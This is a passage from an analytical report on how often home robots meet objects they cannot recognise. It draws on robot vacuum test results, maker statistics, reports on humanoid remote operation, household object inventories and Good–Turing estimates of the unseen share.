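Judging by the success rates, recognition may be a bigger problem than the labels indicate. π0.5 moved the pen in 95% of attempts and packed all the snacks in 55%, but it sorted the blocks in only 10%, and no other model sorted them in more than 5%. Sorting is the only task in which the robot must pick out a particular object, here the pink block, from similar ones. A robot that cannot identify the right block may hover, close its gripper on nothing and start again, and an observer will record this as an unstable grasp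 and a loop rather than a recognition problem.

Recovery rates follow the same pattern. π0.5 recovered from 6 of 12 errors when packing snacks, but from none of 8 when sorting blocks. If the true recovery rate were the same in both tasks, a difference this large would occur only about 2% of the time. The blocks may have been harder to grip than the snacks, so this remains a guess.

Physical Intelligence found nearly the opposite in its own tests of the same model. In the cleaning chores, the robot failed to follow the instruction in 14% of cases and failed to complete the subtask in 17%. If every completed subtask also followed the instruction, then in about four-fifths of the failures the robot did not follow the instruction, and in the rest it followed the instruction but did not complete the subtask. With new kinds of object, the robot did not follow the instruction in any of the failed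 cases.

Some of this disagreement comes from the hardware. The SO-101 has loose joints, jerky motion and limited precision, so it fumbles more than an expensive arm would, and Yu and Qiu chose it partly for that reason. Some comes from the scoring. A robot that drops a plate, picks it up and gets it into the sink still receives a perfect score in the cleaning test, so the score does not reflect the fumble. Not every failure to follow an instruction is a recognition failure, because a robot may identify the named object and still reach for another one out of habit.

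Neither test shows what causes most of a general-purpose robot's failures, and the main cause probably varies with the arm, the task and the number of similar objects within reach. Better labels would answer part of the question. If reviewers noted which object the gripper touched first, they could tell a wrong choice from a bad grip without knowing how the model works internally. In a room with 14 toys, they would also need to count the toys the robot never approached and check whether its cameras had them in view.

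## What robots in customers' homes report: vacuums and the first humanoids

In nearly every trial so far, researchers chose the homes, the objects or the tasks. Robots that people have bought meet whatever is lying about, and vacuums are by far the largest group of these robots. China Daily, citing the market researcher IDC, puts worldwide shipments of household cleaning robots at 32.72 million in 2025. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) quotes an estimate by Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, that customers installed about 20,000 humanoids of all kinds in 2025, with only the low thousands doing any work. With so many robots in homes, vacuum makers could measure how often robots meet things they do not recognise better than any laboratory could, but the best-known figure a maker has released counts things its robots did recognise.

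### How a vacuum deals with something on the floor

A vacuum can recognise an object only if its sensors detect it. Lanctot's guide for the testing company RTINGS, *Our Robot Vacuum Tests*, describes these sensors, which range from bumpers and lasers to cameras. Many models have a laser scanner on top that maps the room well but sits several inches above the floor, so it can miss low objects such as a sock. Models that avoid small objects have extra sensors low on the front, usually a camera and a depth sensor.

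A robot vacuum with a camera classifies each object it detects and uses the class to set how far away it stays. It needs to keep well away from pet waste but can clean close to a shoe. Lanctot explains that keeping well away from every object would leave large parts of the floor dirty.

A Roomba applies the avoidance rule by setting the temporary keep-out zone described earlier. According to iRobot's *What is PrecisionVision™?*, the robot then photographs the obstacle and shows it in the app if the owner has opted in. The owner can tell the robot to avoid that spot in future or to clean around the object, or can tap "Not an obstacle" if nothing was there. Once someone has cleared the floor, the robot can go back to clean the areas it skipped.

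When an object fits none of the robot's classes, the robot's response depends on the object's shape. A robot with a depth sensor can steer around a box it has no name for. If the sensors miss something heavy, the robot bumps into it and turns. Flat, soft things are harder to handle because they barely show up in depth readings and don't press the bumper, so the robot drives over them and may wind them into its brush. Broken glass also lies low. *How to Pick the Best Robot Vacuum with Obstacle Avoidance*, a guide from another maker, Ecovacs, says that if a child drops a glass, the owner should mark a no-go zone in the app.

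iRobot's j series and Combo 10 Max robots run with obstacle avoidance off when they first map a home, and the company tells owners to clear away cables and pet waste beforehand. A log of that run would therefore contain no recognised obstacles, however many there were.

### From two kinds of object to three hundred

iRobot launched the Roomba j7+ in September 2021 with a very short list. Vacuum Wars, an American testing outlet, recalls that it covered only cords and pet waste, and Digital Trends adds headphones. SlashGear reported at the time that shoes and socks would follow in an update, although the company's million training images already included both. The published lists have since grown a great deal:

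| Date | Robot | Kinds of object the maker lists |
|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | Roomba j7+ | 2 or 3 |
| May 2022 | Roomba j7 series | 7 |
| September 2022 | Roomba j series | 11 |
| 2025 | Roborock Saros 10R | 108 |
| 2026 | MOVA V70 Ultra Complete, Narwal Freo 20 | Over 300 |

These figures all come from the makers, and they don't all measure the same thing. In its May 2022 press release, iRobot (2022) named seven kinds of object that the j7 would avoid and said that its vision software could recognise more than 80. It added in a footnote that the robot's behaviour varies by object. The software could therefore recognise many more objects than it had instructions to avoid. The larger figures for Roborock, MOVA and Narwal are for objects recognised, so they are closer in kind to iRobot's 80 than to its seven.

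The four objects added in September 2022 were pet toys, pet bowls, litter boxes and backpacks, according to iRobot (2022). The current support page has ten entries because it groups clothes with towels, drops headphones and adds cats and dogs. Only the entries for cords and pet waste apply to the j6 model.

Reviewers' anecdotes show what a short list leaves out. The Digital Trends reviewer's j7+ avoided charging cables but not a paper bag or a cat toy on a string, neither of which was on the list at the time. The list included pet toys a year later but still omits paper bags. A longer list would not have prevented every problem, though. In *Wires and pet mess are no problem for the clever j7+*, The Ambient reports that its robot avoided all the cables but got stuck among the legs of some dining chairs.

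### The 43 million objects

The same May 2022 release says that j7 robots had detected more than 43 million objects in people's homes, which looks like the most useful count any vacuum maker has published. Turning it into a rate requires knowing how many cleaning runs those robots made. iRobot gives a figure of 2.7 million runs a day, but that covers all its connected models, most of which had no such detector. From mid-September 2021 to the end of April 2022, that would come to roughly 610 million runs. The j7s would have detected about 3.5 objects per run if they made 2% of those runs, or about 0.7 if they made 10%.

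The 43 million figure may be an estimate rather than a count from the robots. According to a footnote to the heading above it, the comparison with other brands is based on objects estimated from US sales. The figure also does not separate new objects from ones the robot has already met, so slippers left beside the bed would be counted again on every run. It presumably includes false alarms as well.

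The figure counts only detections, which is a bigger problem for estimating the encounter rate. It leaves out, for example, a paper bag that the robot ran into without identifying. When iRobot adds to the list of objects its robots can recognise, the total rises even if people's floors stay the same, so a growing count mostly reflects better software.

iRobot has said something about which obstacles matter. Colin Angle, then its chief executive, told CNN that power cords were the most common thing to defeat a Roomba and that pet waste was the most "spectacularly bad", as DesignTAXI relays. He gave no numbers, but the distinction is a good one. Public complaints tend to follow how bad an event was, not how often it happens. CNN's *The new Roomba uses AI to avoid smearing dog poop* tells of an owner who found tracks like crop circles all over her office after the robot had run over a power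 cord and kept circling. She and her husband threw out the rug, the cords and the Roomba. The thousands of people whose robot chewed a phone charger that week had no story for CNN.

Claims under the company's replacement offer could provide a firmer count. iRobot promises a new robot to anyone whose Roomba fails to avoid solid pet waste in the first year, but the terms exclude every other material and require the robot to have come from iRobot or an authorised seller. The number of claims would therefore be a minimum count of failures to recognise pet waste. It would not measure encounters with out-of-vocabulary objects, since pet waste has been on the list from the start.

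### What the independent tests measure

Testers know how many objects they put in a robot's path, so they can calculate a failure rate. Lanctot describes the RTINGS test, which places nine obstacles in the same positions for every robot. Five are on bare floor (shoes, a sock, an extension cord, a steel pet bowl and fake pet waste) and four are on carpet (shoes, a sock, a USB cord and fake pet waste). Each robot makes three runs.

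The company's page *iRobot Roomba j7+ vs Roomba i1* compares the camera-equipped j7 with a cheaper model that doesn't recognise objects. The percentages below are the published figures, and the counts are the only whole numbers that match them for three runs over nine obstacles.

| | Roomba j7 | Roomba i1 |
|---|---|---|
| Avoided on bare floor | 93% (14 of 15) | 0% (0 of 15) |
| Avoided on carpet | 58% (7 of 12) | 0% (0 of 12) |
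| Needed help on bare floor | 0% | 27% (4 of 15) |
| Needed help on carpet | 0% | 25% (3 of 12) |

Lanctot says the score uses the worst of the three runs, but a single run with five objects cannot produce 93%, so these figures must combine all three runs.

The j7 failed to avoid 6 of 27 obstacles. It always avoided the fake waste, so the six were shoes, socks, cords or the bowl, all of which are on iRobot's current list. In each case, the robot therefore either failed to recognise a listed object or steered around it poorly. Five of the six failures happened on carpet.

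The i1 touched everything, but a person had to help it only seven times. RTINGS counts any contact with the fake waste as needing help, and the i1 touched the waste six times. If the testers followed that rule, only one of the other 21 contacts required a rescue. Most of what a vacuum fails to recognise does it little harm, at least in that room, and an owner who noticed only the rescues would have missed 20 of those 21 contacts.

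Other laboratories get very different scores. Vacuum Wars' *The Best Robot Vacuum Obstacle Avoidance in 2026* ranks robots on a course of 24 objects. The top robot, the Eufy Omni S2, avoided all 24, and the next four avoided 23 each. Techwalla's *How Robot Vacuums Are Tested* describes CNET's laboratory tests of 24 models with six obstacles. Seven models avoided none of the obstacles, including the 3i S10 Ultra, whose maker advertises "perfect obstacle avoidance". The best model avoided five.

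Part of the gap comes from comparing a top five with a whole batch. The courses also differ. The Yeedi M14 Plus was among the best in CNET's batch, with five out of six, but Vacuum Wars gave it 3.26 for obstacle avoidance, just below the average of 3.27. Three of CNET's six obstacles are pet waste placed at different angles, so a robot that handles pet waste well passes half the course. Scores also depend on a robot's settings. Vacuum Wars (2025) gave the Roborock Saros 10R a perfect 24 with avoidance at maximum sensitivity, but an owner who dislikes the uncleaned strips this leaves along furniture may well lower the setting.

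A robot with a perfect score may still miss many obstacles. If each object counts once, a robot that misses 12% of obstacles would avoid all 24 in about one test in twenty. Outlets that test hundreds of models and publish the top of the ranking will also include some that scored well by luck.

The number of object types a robot is listed as recognising is a poor guide to any of these scores. The Saros 10R, which recognises 108 kinds of object, scored one point higher than two robots that recognise over 300. Vacuum Wars lists the Yeedi as recognising none, which may only mean that the maker published no number, yet it did well in CNET's testing. Techwalla's account suggests that robots that clean hard tend to be worse at avoiding objects, because speed and suction leave less time for checking the floor. One maker warns in its app that pet-hair mode may reduce avoidance. Two robots with the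 same camera and the same object list could therefore fail at quite different rates.

All these courses share a limitation that matters more here. The table compares their obstacles with iRobot's current list:

| Course | Obstacles | On iRobot's list |
|---|---|---|
| RTINGS | Shoes, socks, cords, pet bowl, pet waste | All |
| CNET | Pet waste, lamp cord, pet toy, sock | All |
| Vacuum Wars | Cords, shoes, fabric, toys, pet waste, other low items | Most |
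| Modern Castle | Mug, shoe, cord, pet waste | All but the mug |

Testers choose objects that are known to cause trouble, and makers list the same objects, so the tests measure how often robots fail with listed objects and provide almost no evidence about unlisted ones. Modern Castle's mug, which is unlisted, is a small exception. The Roborock S8 Pro Ultra failed to avoid it, but the same robot also failed with the cord, so we can't conclude that it failed because the mug was unlisted. A tester could improve the tests with little effort by adding five or six objects that are on no maker's list, changing them every year and reporting their results separately.

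Parts of the room cause problems too. RTINGS' *MOVA MOBIUS 60 Robot Vacuum Review* (August 2026) found that the robot reliably avoids obstacles and pet waste but gets stuck on tasselled rugs and has trouble with mirrors. An obstacle course without tasselled rugs or mirrors would have missed these problems.

### Owners who tidy up first

Owners normally clear the floor before running a robot vacuum. Lanctot says owners of robots without obstacle avoidance must either declutter every room or be ready to rescue the machine. Better robots reduce this work but don't eliminate it. iRobot promises only "less pick up" on its product page, *Roomba® j7 Robot Vacuum*, and Vacuum Wars advised busy households to tidy up even for the Saros 10R, after it received a perfect score.

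All this tidying lowers the encounter rate that a robot would record:

measured rate = rate in the home as people leave it × (1 − share removed beforehand)

An owner who removes 80% of the things on the floor cuts the measured rate to a fifth. The most troublesome objects disappear from the log first, because people learn from experience. After the robot has sucked up a phone charger, its owner puts the charger on a shelf before every run. The German team did much the same when it fastened down carpets before bringing its companion robot into people's homes.

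Tidying also makes it hard to see whether robots are improving. These figures are invented:

| Per cleaning run | Older robot | Newer robot |
|---|---|---|
| Things left on the floor | 10 | 10 |
| Things the owner removes first | 8 | 3 |
| Things the robot meets | 2 | 7 |
| Chance that recognition fails | 1 in 2 | 1 in 7 |
| Recognition failures | 1 | 1 |

The newer robot is three and a half times as good at recognising things. Its owner has noticed and tidies less, so failures per run stay the same while the encounter rate appears to have more than tripled. Someone reading only the logs might conclude that homes had become messier and robots hadn't improved.

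Researchers could correct for this by asking owners to photograph the floor before they tidy it, or to skip tidying on randomly chosen days. The second method is more reliable but harder for some owners, such as those with a puppy.

### NEO and the remote operator

For humanoids in homes, the closest measure to a failure count would be a handover rate, the share of chores or hours in which a person takes control remotely. The best-known case is NEO, a soft-bodied humanoid that 1X sells for $20,000 or rents out for $499 a month. Merritt (2026), in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*, gives its battery life as four hours. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, reports that the first deliveries of Tesla's rival robot, Optimus, have slipped to late 2027, so it will supply no customer data for some time.

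When Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal tried 1X's NEO in October 2025, a remote operator controlled every task, according to DroneXL (2025). Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) reports that the reviewer Marques Brownlee afterwards pointed out that 1X had labelled two scenes in its video, answering the door and putting away dishes, as the robot's own work. Bernt Børnich, the head of 1X, replied that everything the video presented as AI was fully autonomous and that he hoped to ship a mostly autonomous robot in 2026.

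Later reports are more cautious. In July 2026, Mielnik wrote in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, on the Polish technology site CHIP, that NEO would reach American homes at the end of the year and that operators would control it at first. That October, the Russian magazine Компьютерра described a robot already on sale but run by someone in a VR headset, in *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом*. 1X says on its own page that NEO is autonomous "by default" and that customers can book a company expert for any chore it doesn't know. OODA Loop noted before the launch that the company had not specified which functions would work without a person. None of these accounts gives a handover rate.

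If 1X did publish a handover rate, it would be only an upper bound on how often NEO fails to recognise something, because people take control for many reasons. A customer may book an expert to do the ironing before the robot has tried it. An operator may step in because the gripper keeps slipping or, as the chief executive of another robot maker told The Verge, because safety in the home requires it. 1X also benefits from remote operation because the recordings become its training data. The Robot Report suggests selling NEO as a way for people to work remotely, in which case handovers would be the service itself. The handover rate in the Journal's test was 100%, which puts no limit on the rate of recognition failures because the robot was never left to recognise anything by itself.

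The handover rate is also an upper bound only on the recognition failures that somebody notices. In a hypothetical month of 100 chores, customers book an operator for 25 that the robot doesn't know, and operators step in for ten more because of bad grasps and another five because the robot can't identify something. In eight of the remaining 60, the robot mistakes one object for another and nobody notices. The handover rate is 40%, above the 13% of chores with a recognition failure. If 1X then teaches the robot the 25 unknown chores and fixes its grip, and those chores go smoothly, the handover rate falls to 5%, but recognition still fails in 13% of chores. As robots get more independent, the handover rate can drop below the recognition failure rate.

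Even so, handovers in homes would be worth recording. It Can Think's *How Much Is Robot Deployment Data Worth?*, an essay on a robotics blog, argues that robots at work seldom meet new situations that provide useful data. Their owners need success rates of 97% or more and get them by restricting the task until little unexpected can happen, much as people tidy the floor for a robot vacuum. The essay names the home as the clearest exception. It mentions 1X and Weave Robotics as companies that can step in remotely when a robot is stuck, but calls this an excruciating way to collect data.

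Videos can't replace such records. Token Runner checked ten popular videos from humanoid makers in October 2026. Three, all from Figure, were labelled as showing an autonomous robot, one was partly labelled, five didn't indicate whether the robot was autonomous, and the site couldn't check the last. Makers also choose which attempts to show, so even a truthful label doesn't show how many attempts came before.

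### What a useful log would contain

Public data on customers' robots do not include hours of operation, so counts such as the 43 million cannot be converted into rates. The sources also define an event differently. iRobot counted detections, Vacuum Wars looks for direct contact, RTINGS also includes requests for help, and Figure, in its 30-home trial, counted any safety intervention as a failed attempt. Near misses go unreported because the robot keeps going and the owner is not there to see them.

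Some of the necessary records already exist. Consumer NZ's *Robot vacuum cleaners* checks whether vacuum apps keep logs of paths, obstacles, cleaning time and battery use. For robots with arms, *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (Grid Robotics, 2026) proposes software that records what an object is, where it is and when it was observed. After each action, the software would check separately whether the robot accepted the command, whether the movement ended, whether the physical result holds and whether it is what the user wanted. These checks would catch a grasp that the robot reported as successful while the cup was still on the shelf.

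A log that could support an encounter rate would need these fields:

| Field | What it would supply |
|---|---|
| Minutes worked and floor area covered, with remote operation separate | The denominator |
| Each object sensed, with its best label, the confidence and the version of the list | Whether an object was unlisted or the robot missed a listed one |
| Bumper hits and brush jams with no object sensed beforehand | Near misses that no owner reported |
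| No-go zones and "Not an obstacle" taps | Hazards that owners handled themselves, and false alarms |
| Who started each handover, whether it was booked, and why | The handovers that recognition caused |
| Pictures from randomly chosen uneventful moments, with a household member's account of what was there | Mistakes that the robot never noticed |

Recording bumper hits probably yields the most useful evidence for the effort, since every vacuum has a bumper and no picture is needed. The random pictures take far more effort, because someone has to look at them and the household has to agree. iRobot can't see its customers' obstacle photographs unless they contribute them, and it deletes the others after 30 days. People who volunteer pictures of their floors may also have tidier floors than most. But even a modest number of pictures would be informative. If household members checked 300 random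 moments and found no mistakes, the robot would very probably be making undetected mistakes in fewer than 1% of such moments.

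## Estimating how much of a home's contents is new to the robot

Until makers publish logs like that, researchers have to estimate the encounter rate indirectly. For new kinds of object, it is

encounter rate = objects met per hour × unseen share

The number of objects a robot meets per hour depends on its job and can be counted with a camera. The unseen share (the chance that the next object is of a kind new to the robot) depends on what people keep at home. Several research groups have counted household objects, mostly for purposes unrelated to robots.

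If a robot has a fixed list of object names, its developer can measure the gaps in that list without any theory by picking objects at random in people's homes and looking each one up. The tally of OK-Robot's requests was a similar check, although the team did not pick the objects at random. Theory helps when the list or the training data comes from homes the developer has already visited. Everything in those homes already has a name, and the developer wants to know how often the next home will contain something that doesn't.

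### What people keep at home

The most thorough inventory of household possessions is *Life at Home in the Twenty-First Century* (Arnold, Graesch and colleagues, 2017), a study by archaeologists and anthropologists of 32 middle-class family homes in Los Angeles. The team spent a week in each home between 2001 and 2005. Coders then counted the visible objects of about 200 types in nearly 20,000 photographs. Even without counting anything inside a drawer, cabinet or box, they found 2,260 objects in two bedrooms and the living room of one small house.

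A few types of object make up much of the total. The average family had 438 books and magazines on view, 212 music CDs, 139 toys, 90 DVDs and video tapes, and 39 pairs of shoes. Storage areas are more varied. One garage held 511 visible objects in nearly 65 categories, or about eight per category. The number of visible objects also differs greatly between homes. The six families with the most crowded refrigerator doors averaged 1,448 objects on view in their main rooms, compared with 322 for the seven families with the barest doors. A tidying robot could therefore meet four times as many unfamiliar objects in one home as in another, even if the same share of objects were new to it in both.

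In an inventory, a book that nobody has opened for years counts as much as the mug someone uses every morning. Video from head-mounted cameras better reflects what a robot would meet, because it records what people look at and handle. EPIC-KITCHENS-100 contains 100 hours of such video from 37 people in 45 places. According to *Multi-Modal Temporal Convolutional Network for Anticipating Actions in Egocentric Videos* (2021), it has 89,977 labelled actions and 300 classes of noun. The 228 rarest nouns account for 20% of the instances, so the other 72 account for 80%. If each action involves one noun, each common noun appears about 1,000 times on average and each rare one about 80 times.

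Recordings from head cameras worn by infants show a similar pattern. In *Real-world statistics at two timescales and a mechanism for infant learning*, 14 infants wore the cameras at home for 67 hours, and the researchers measured how long each category of object was in view during 87 mealtimes. *A Developmental Approach to Machine Learning?*, a review covering a related set of 147 mealtimes, reports that very few kinds of object were almost always present and most were rare. These studies are better evidence that most kinds of object are rare than of how many rare kinds there are. The 14-infant study considered only 89 categories, all with names that children normally understand before 18 months, which excludes most of the unusual objects in a kitchen.

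Developers now train robots on head-camera videos too. *EgoScale* (2026) finds that many of the objects, tasks and environments in one large collection appear only rarely. Only 9.5% of the collection's video hours come from homes, so much of what robots learn from it about objects comes from workplaces and other settings.

Collections of labelled images usually start from a fixed list of classes, which hides how many kinds of object appear only rarely. *Language-Grounded Indoor 3D Semantic Segmentation in the Wild* raised the number of classes in the benchmark for the indoor scans behind OK-Robot's list from 20 to 200, using the same rooms. Class frequencies varied so widely that plotting them required a logarithmic scale. In *Natural Vocabulary Emerges from Free-Form Annotations* (2019), annotators working without a list named an average of 7.5 classes per image, compared with 3.5 in COCO,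 a widely used photograph collection with a list of 80 classes.

ADE20K is the most useful collection for estimating what share of objects will be of an unseen kind. *Semantic Understanding of Scenes through the ADE20K Dataset* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) describes how one expert labelled everything in about 25,000 photographs, adding a name whenever something new appeared. The list grew to 2,693 kinds of object and background. New kinds became rarer as the work went on but never stopped appearing, and by the end the annotator was adding one for every 300 objects labelled. This is a direct measurement of the unseen share, about 0.3%. The average photograph contained 19.5 objects, so at that rate a new kind appeared about once every 15 photographs.

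The 0.3% is far too low for a home robot, because few robots start with 2,693 names. The figure covers streets and landscapes as well as rooms, and many of the "objects" it counts are walls, floors and sky, which a robot does not have to fetch.

### Other countries and other incomes

Los Angeles is an unusual place to count toys because, as Arnold and colleagues note, American families buy more than 40% of the world's toys but have 3.1% of its children. Researchers have few complete inventories of homes elsewhere, but they have tested how well vision models recognise household objects from around the world. Most of the evidence comes from Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of everyday possessions, each labelled with the household's monthly income.

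*Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (2019) tested publicly available recognition systems on these photographs. They did about 10% worse in homes with less than $50 a month than in homes with more than $3,500. Newer models do better everywhere, but a gap remains. *DINOv3* (2025), which presents a large vision model from Meta, gives these scores for it and two predecessors:

| Model | Low income | Medium income | High income | Africa | Asia | Americas | Europe |
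|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEERv2 | 59.7 | 78.5 | 86.6 | 65.9 | 76.3 | 81.1 | 85.6 |
| DINOv2 | 67.4 | 83.3 | 90.5 | 74.0 | 81.6 | 86.2 | 89.7 |
| DINOv3 | 69.6 | 85.7 | 90.9 | 76.7 | 83.0 | 88.0 | 90.7 |

The gap in scores between low-income and high-income homes shrank from 27 points to 21. But if the scores are percentages correct, the relative gap in failure rates did not narrow: SEERv2 failed 3 times as often in low-income homes as in high-income ones, and DINOv3 failed 3.3 times as often.

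The newest test gives the opposite result on the size of the gap. *STAMP* (September 2026) proposes a way to predict which models will cope with unfamiliar data and tests it on 1,600 Dollar Street images. The models it rates highly do better at every income level, but they gain more points in richer homes. Both results may be right. The 1,600 images come from households with incomes of $210 to $1,841 a month, which leaves out the poorest homes in the full collection, and DINOv3's score for high-income homes is so close to the maximum that it had little room to rise.

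Part of the gap may also come from the labels. In *Culture Affordance Atlas*, Nwatu, Bai and colleagues (2025) compared the topic of each Dollar Street photograph with what it shows. They found a straw mat under "bed", charcoal for cleaning teeth under "toothpaste", and clay pots under "refrigerator". On average, 38% of images did not match their topic, though this figure is approximate because a language model judged the mismatches. If a model answers "mat" for the straw mat, that answer counts as wrong, so some of the apparent failures in poorer homes are correct answers.

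Nwatu and colleagues also tried replacing each object's name with a description of its use, such as "object that provides a place to sleep". For CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, this reduced the gap between richer and poorer homes by a median of 6 points. However, CLIP found fewer of the right pictures overall, and a description of something that cleans dishes returned pictures of dishes. A robot could use such descriptions to find things it has no name for, but it would make more wrong matches.

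Regional differences may matter to robot makers sooner than the income gap, since few households on $200 a month will buy a $20,000 humanoid. But the regional scores don't separate the effect of region from that of income, because average incomes also differ between regions. A developer who collects data in California and sells in Jakarta would do better to count objects in some Jakarta homes than to apply a correction from this table.

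### The exponent of the tail

Zhou and colleagues found that object frequencies in ADE20K roughly follow Zipf's law, the best-known example of a power law. Under a power law, the share of all objects that belong to the r-th most common kind is

p(r) = C / r^a

Here r is the rank (1 for the most common kind), a is the exponent, and C is the constant that makes the shares add up to 1. A larger exponent means kinds become rare faster. The hundredth kind is a hundredth as common as the first when a = 1, which is Zipf's law, and one ten-thousandth as common when a = 2.

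The exponent a determines how much coverage a longer list of names adds. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of household object. If a = 1, the 100 most common kinds cover 53% of objects, 200 cover 60%, and 400 cover 67%. Each doubling adds seven points but takes twice as many new names as the one before. If a = 2, the ten most common kinds cover 94% of objects, and the next ten add only three points because little is left to cover.

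Real kitchens seem to be closer to a = 1. With that exponent and 300 kinds, the 72 most common would cover 77% of instances. In EPIC-KITCHENS-100 they cover 80%, so an exponent slightly above 1 would fit. But this checks only one point on the curve, and the curve could depart from a power law among the rarest nouns, which matter most for the unseen share.

### Good–Turing: counting what turned up once

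A developer can estimate the unseen share without assuming a power law or knowing how many kinds exist. The Good–Turing estimate, which goes back to a 1953 paper by the statistician I. J. Good and to Alan Turing, is

U ≈ Φ₁ / n

where U is the unseen share, n is the number of objects observed, and Φ₁ is the number of kinds observed exactly once.

We can pick one object at random from the collection and treat it as the next one to arrive. It would be new only if the collection held no other object of its kind. There are Φ₁ such objects among the n, so the chance of picking one is Φ₁/n. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) describes the same problem as drawing coloured balls from an urn. The naive estimate sets each colour's probability to its share of the balls drawn so far, which leaves zero probability for colours that haven't come up yet.

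*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the estimate's worst-case mean squared error is about 0.61/n to 0.62/n for n independent observations. The typical error, taken as the square root, is therefore at most about 0.78/√n, which is eight percentage points for 100 objects, 2.5 for 1,000 and 0.8 for 10,000.

Small shares are harder to estimate in relative terms. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) explains that no method can keep the estimated share proportionally close to the true share for every possible distribution. If an estimate from 10,000 objects is 0.1%, the true share could be several times higher and still fall within the 0.8-point margin.

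### The growth curve

The Good–Turing estimate applies to the next object. To predict what will happen after another thousand, one can plot the number of kinds found against the number of objects observed. A common formula for this curve is Heaps' law:

V(n) = K n^β

V(n) is the number of kinds found among n objects, K sets the scale, and β, which lies between 0 and 1, sets how fast the list of kinds keeps growing. New kinds would keep appearing at a constant rate if β were 1, and the list would never grow if β were 0. For a power law with exponent a above 1 and an infinite tail, β = 1/a, so steeper tails produce fewer new kinds.

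*Sekai2* (2026) fits β for words rather than objects. Its video descriptions contain about 39 million words, 67,358 of them distinct, and the fitted β is about 0.43. Doubling the amount of text would therefore increase the number of distinct words by about 35% (2^0.43 ≈ 1.35).

The slope of the curve is the expected number of new kinds per additional object, which is the unseen share again:

U ≈ β V(n) / n

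This makes it possible to estimate β from ADE20K, whose photographs contain about 490,000 labelled objects (25,000 × 19.5) of 2,693 kinds. By the end, one object in 300 was of a new kind. Those figures imply β ≈ 0.6. At that value, halving the unseen share takes nearly six times as many objects, so collecting more data soon becomes an inefficient way to reduce it.

If the curve had the same shape from the start, the annotator's unseen share after the first 200 kinds would have been about 2%. OK-Robot's list was about that long, yet 35% of requests in untidied homes were for objects not on it, even under the loose rule. Most of this difference probably comes from what each study counted. The photographs contain many walls, windows and chairs, which lower the unseen share, while the OK-Robot team chose small things that would fit in a gripper. An estimate for a robot that tidies shelves should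 therefore be based on the contents of shelves.

### Two refrigerator doors

Arnold and colleagues publish complete counts of what two of their families had on the refrigerator, which is enough for a small worked example:

| Kind | Family 1 | Family 19 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnets | 52 | 46 | 98 |
| Photographs | 35 | 2 | 37 |
| Calendars | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Magnetic photo frames | 6 | 2 | 8 |
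| Child's art projects | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Schedules | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Coupons | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Postcards, awards | 1 of each | 0 | 1 of each |
| Schoolwork, lists, invitations, rosters, white boards, charts, take-out menus | 0 | 1 of each | 1 of each |
| All objects | 97 | 78 | 175 |

Together the doors hold n = 175 objects of V = 16 kinds, and Φ₁ = 9 of the kinds occur once. The estimated unseen share is

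9 / 175 ≈ 5.1%

so about one in twenty further objects should be of a new kind. The typical error for 175 independent objects could be as large as six points, so the true share might be close to zero or above 10%.

Now suppose that a developer builds a list of names from these doors, starting with the most common kind and doubling the list each time:

| Names on the list | Objects covered (of 175) | Share covered | Gain from doubling | Gain per added name |
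|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 | 56% | | |
| 2 | 135 | 77% | 21 points | 21 points |
| 4 | 155 | 89% | 11 points | 6 points |
| 8 | 167 | 95% | 7 points | 2 points |
| 16 | 175 | 100% | 5 points | 0.6 points |

The second name adds about 37 times as much coverage as each of the last eight. The 100% in the bottom row is too high because the developer took the names from the same objects used to measure coverage. The 16 names should have about a 95% chance of covering the next object, which is 100% minus the unseen share.

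The growth curve predicts what a further doubling would achieve. Since U is about Φ₁/n and also about βV/n, β must be about Φ₁/V, or 9/16 ≈ 0.56. To find 32 kinds, the developer would need about 3.4 times as many objects:

175 × 2^(1/0.56) ≈ 600

At that point the unseen share would be 0.56 × 32 / 600 ≈ 3%, and coverage would have risen from 95% to 97%. The developer would have catalogued another 425 objects and added 16 names to gain two percentage points.

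Full-size lists show the same diminishing return. Nwatu and colleagues took the 100 rarest objects in their relabelled household photographs, such as a calabash and an earthen pot, and looked for each in the class lists of several well-known image collections. These are four of them:

| List | Names | Rare household objects included (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| COCO | 80 | 2 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 8 |
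| LVIS | 1,230 | 28 |
| Open Images | 19,868 | 61 |

Going from COCO to LVIS adds 44 names for each additional rare object covered, and going from LVIS to Open Images adds 565. Coverage also depends on which names are on the list, since LVIS is only slightly longer than ImageNet but covers more than three times as many of the rare objects. Thirty-four of the objects had no match in any of the seven lists checked, though a few of these may be present under a synonym.

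### Why ten homes are closer to ten observations

The formulas assume that each object is an independent draw, and objects in a home are nothing like that. A family with one Barbie often has twenty. The refrigerator doors show how much this matters. Suppose the developer had visited only one of the two homes, made the estimate there, and then sent the robot to the other:

| Home visited first | Estimated unseen share | Objects of new kinds in the other home |
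|---|---|---|
| Family 1 | 4 of 97 (4%) | 21 of 78 (27%) |
| Family 19 | 8 of 78 (10%) | 2 of 97 (2%) |

One estimate is too low by a factor of more than six, and the other is too high by a factor of five. Twelve of the 21 surprises in Family 19's home were calendars. The formula counts each calendar as a separate piece of evidence, although all twelve reflect the same family habit.

Survey statisticians express the loss of information through an effective sample size:

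effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1) ρ)

where m is the number of objects counted in each home and ρ measures how much more alike two objects from one home are than two from different homes, on a scale from 0 to 1. Take ten homes with 1,000 objects each. If ρ is 0.1, the 10,000 objects are worth about 99 independent ones, and the worst-case error is around eight points instead of 0.8. If ρ is 0.5, they are worth 20, and if it is 1, they are worth ten. These values of ρ are invented, and the formula is only a guide here because it was made for averages. But even a small ρ means that visiting more homes helps much more than counting more objects in each.

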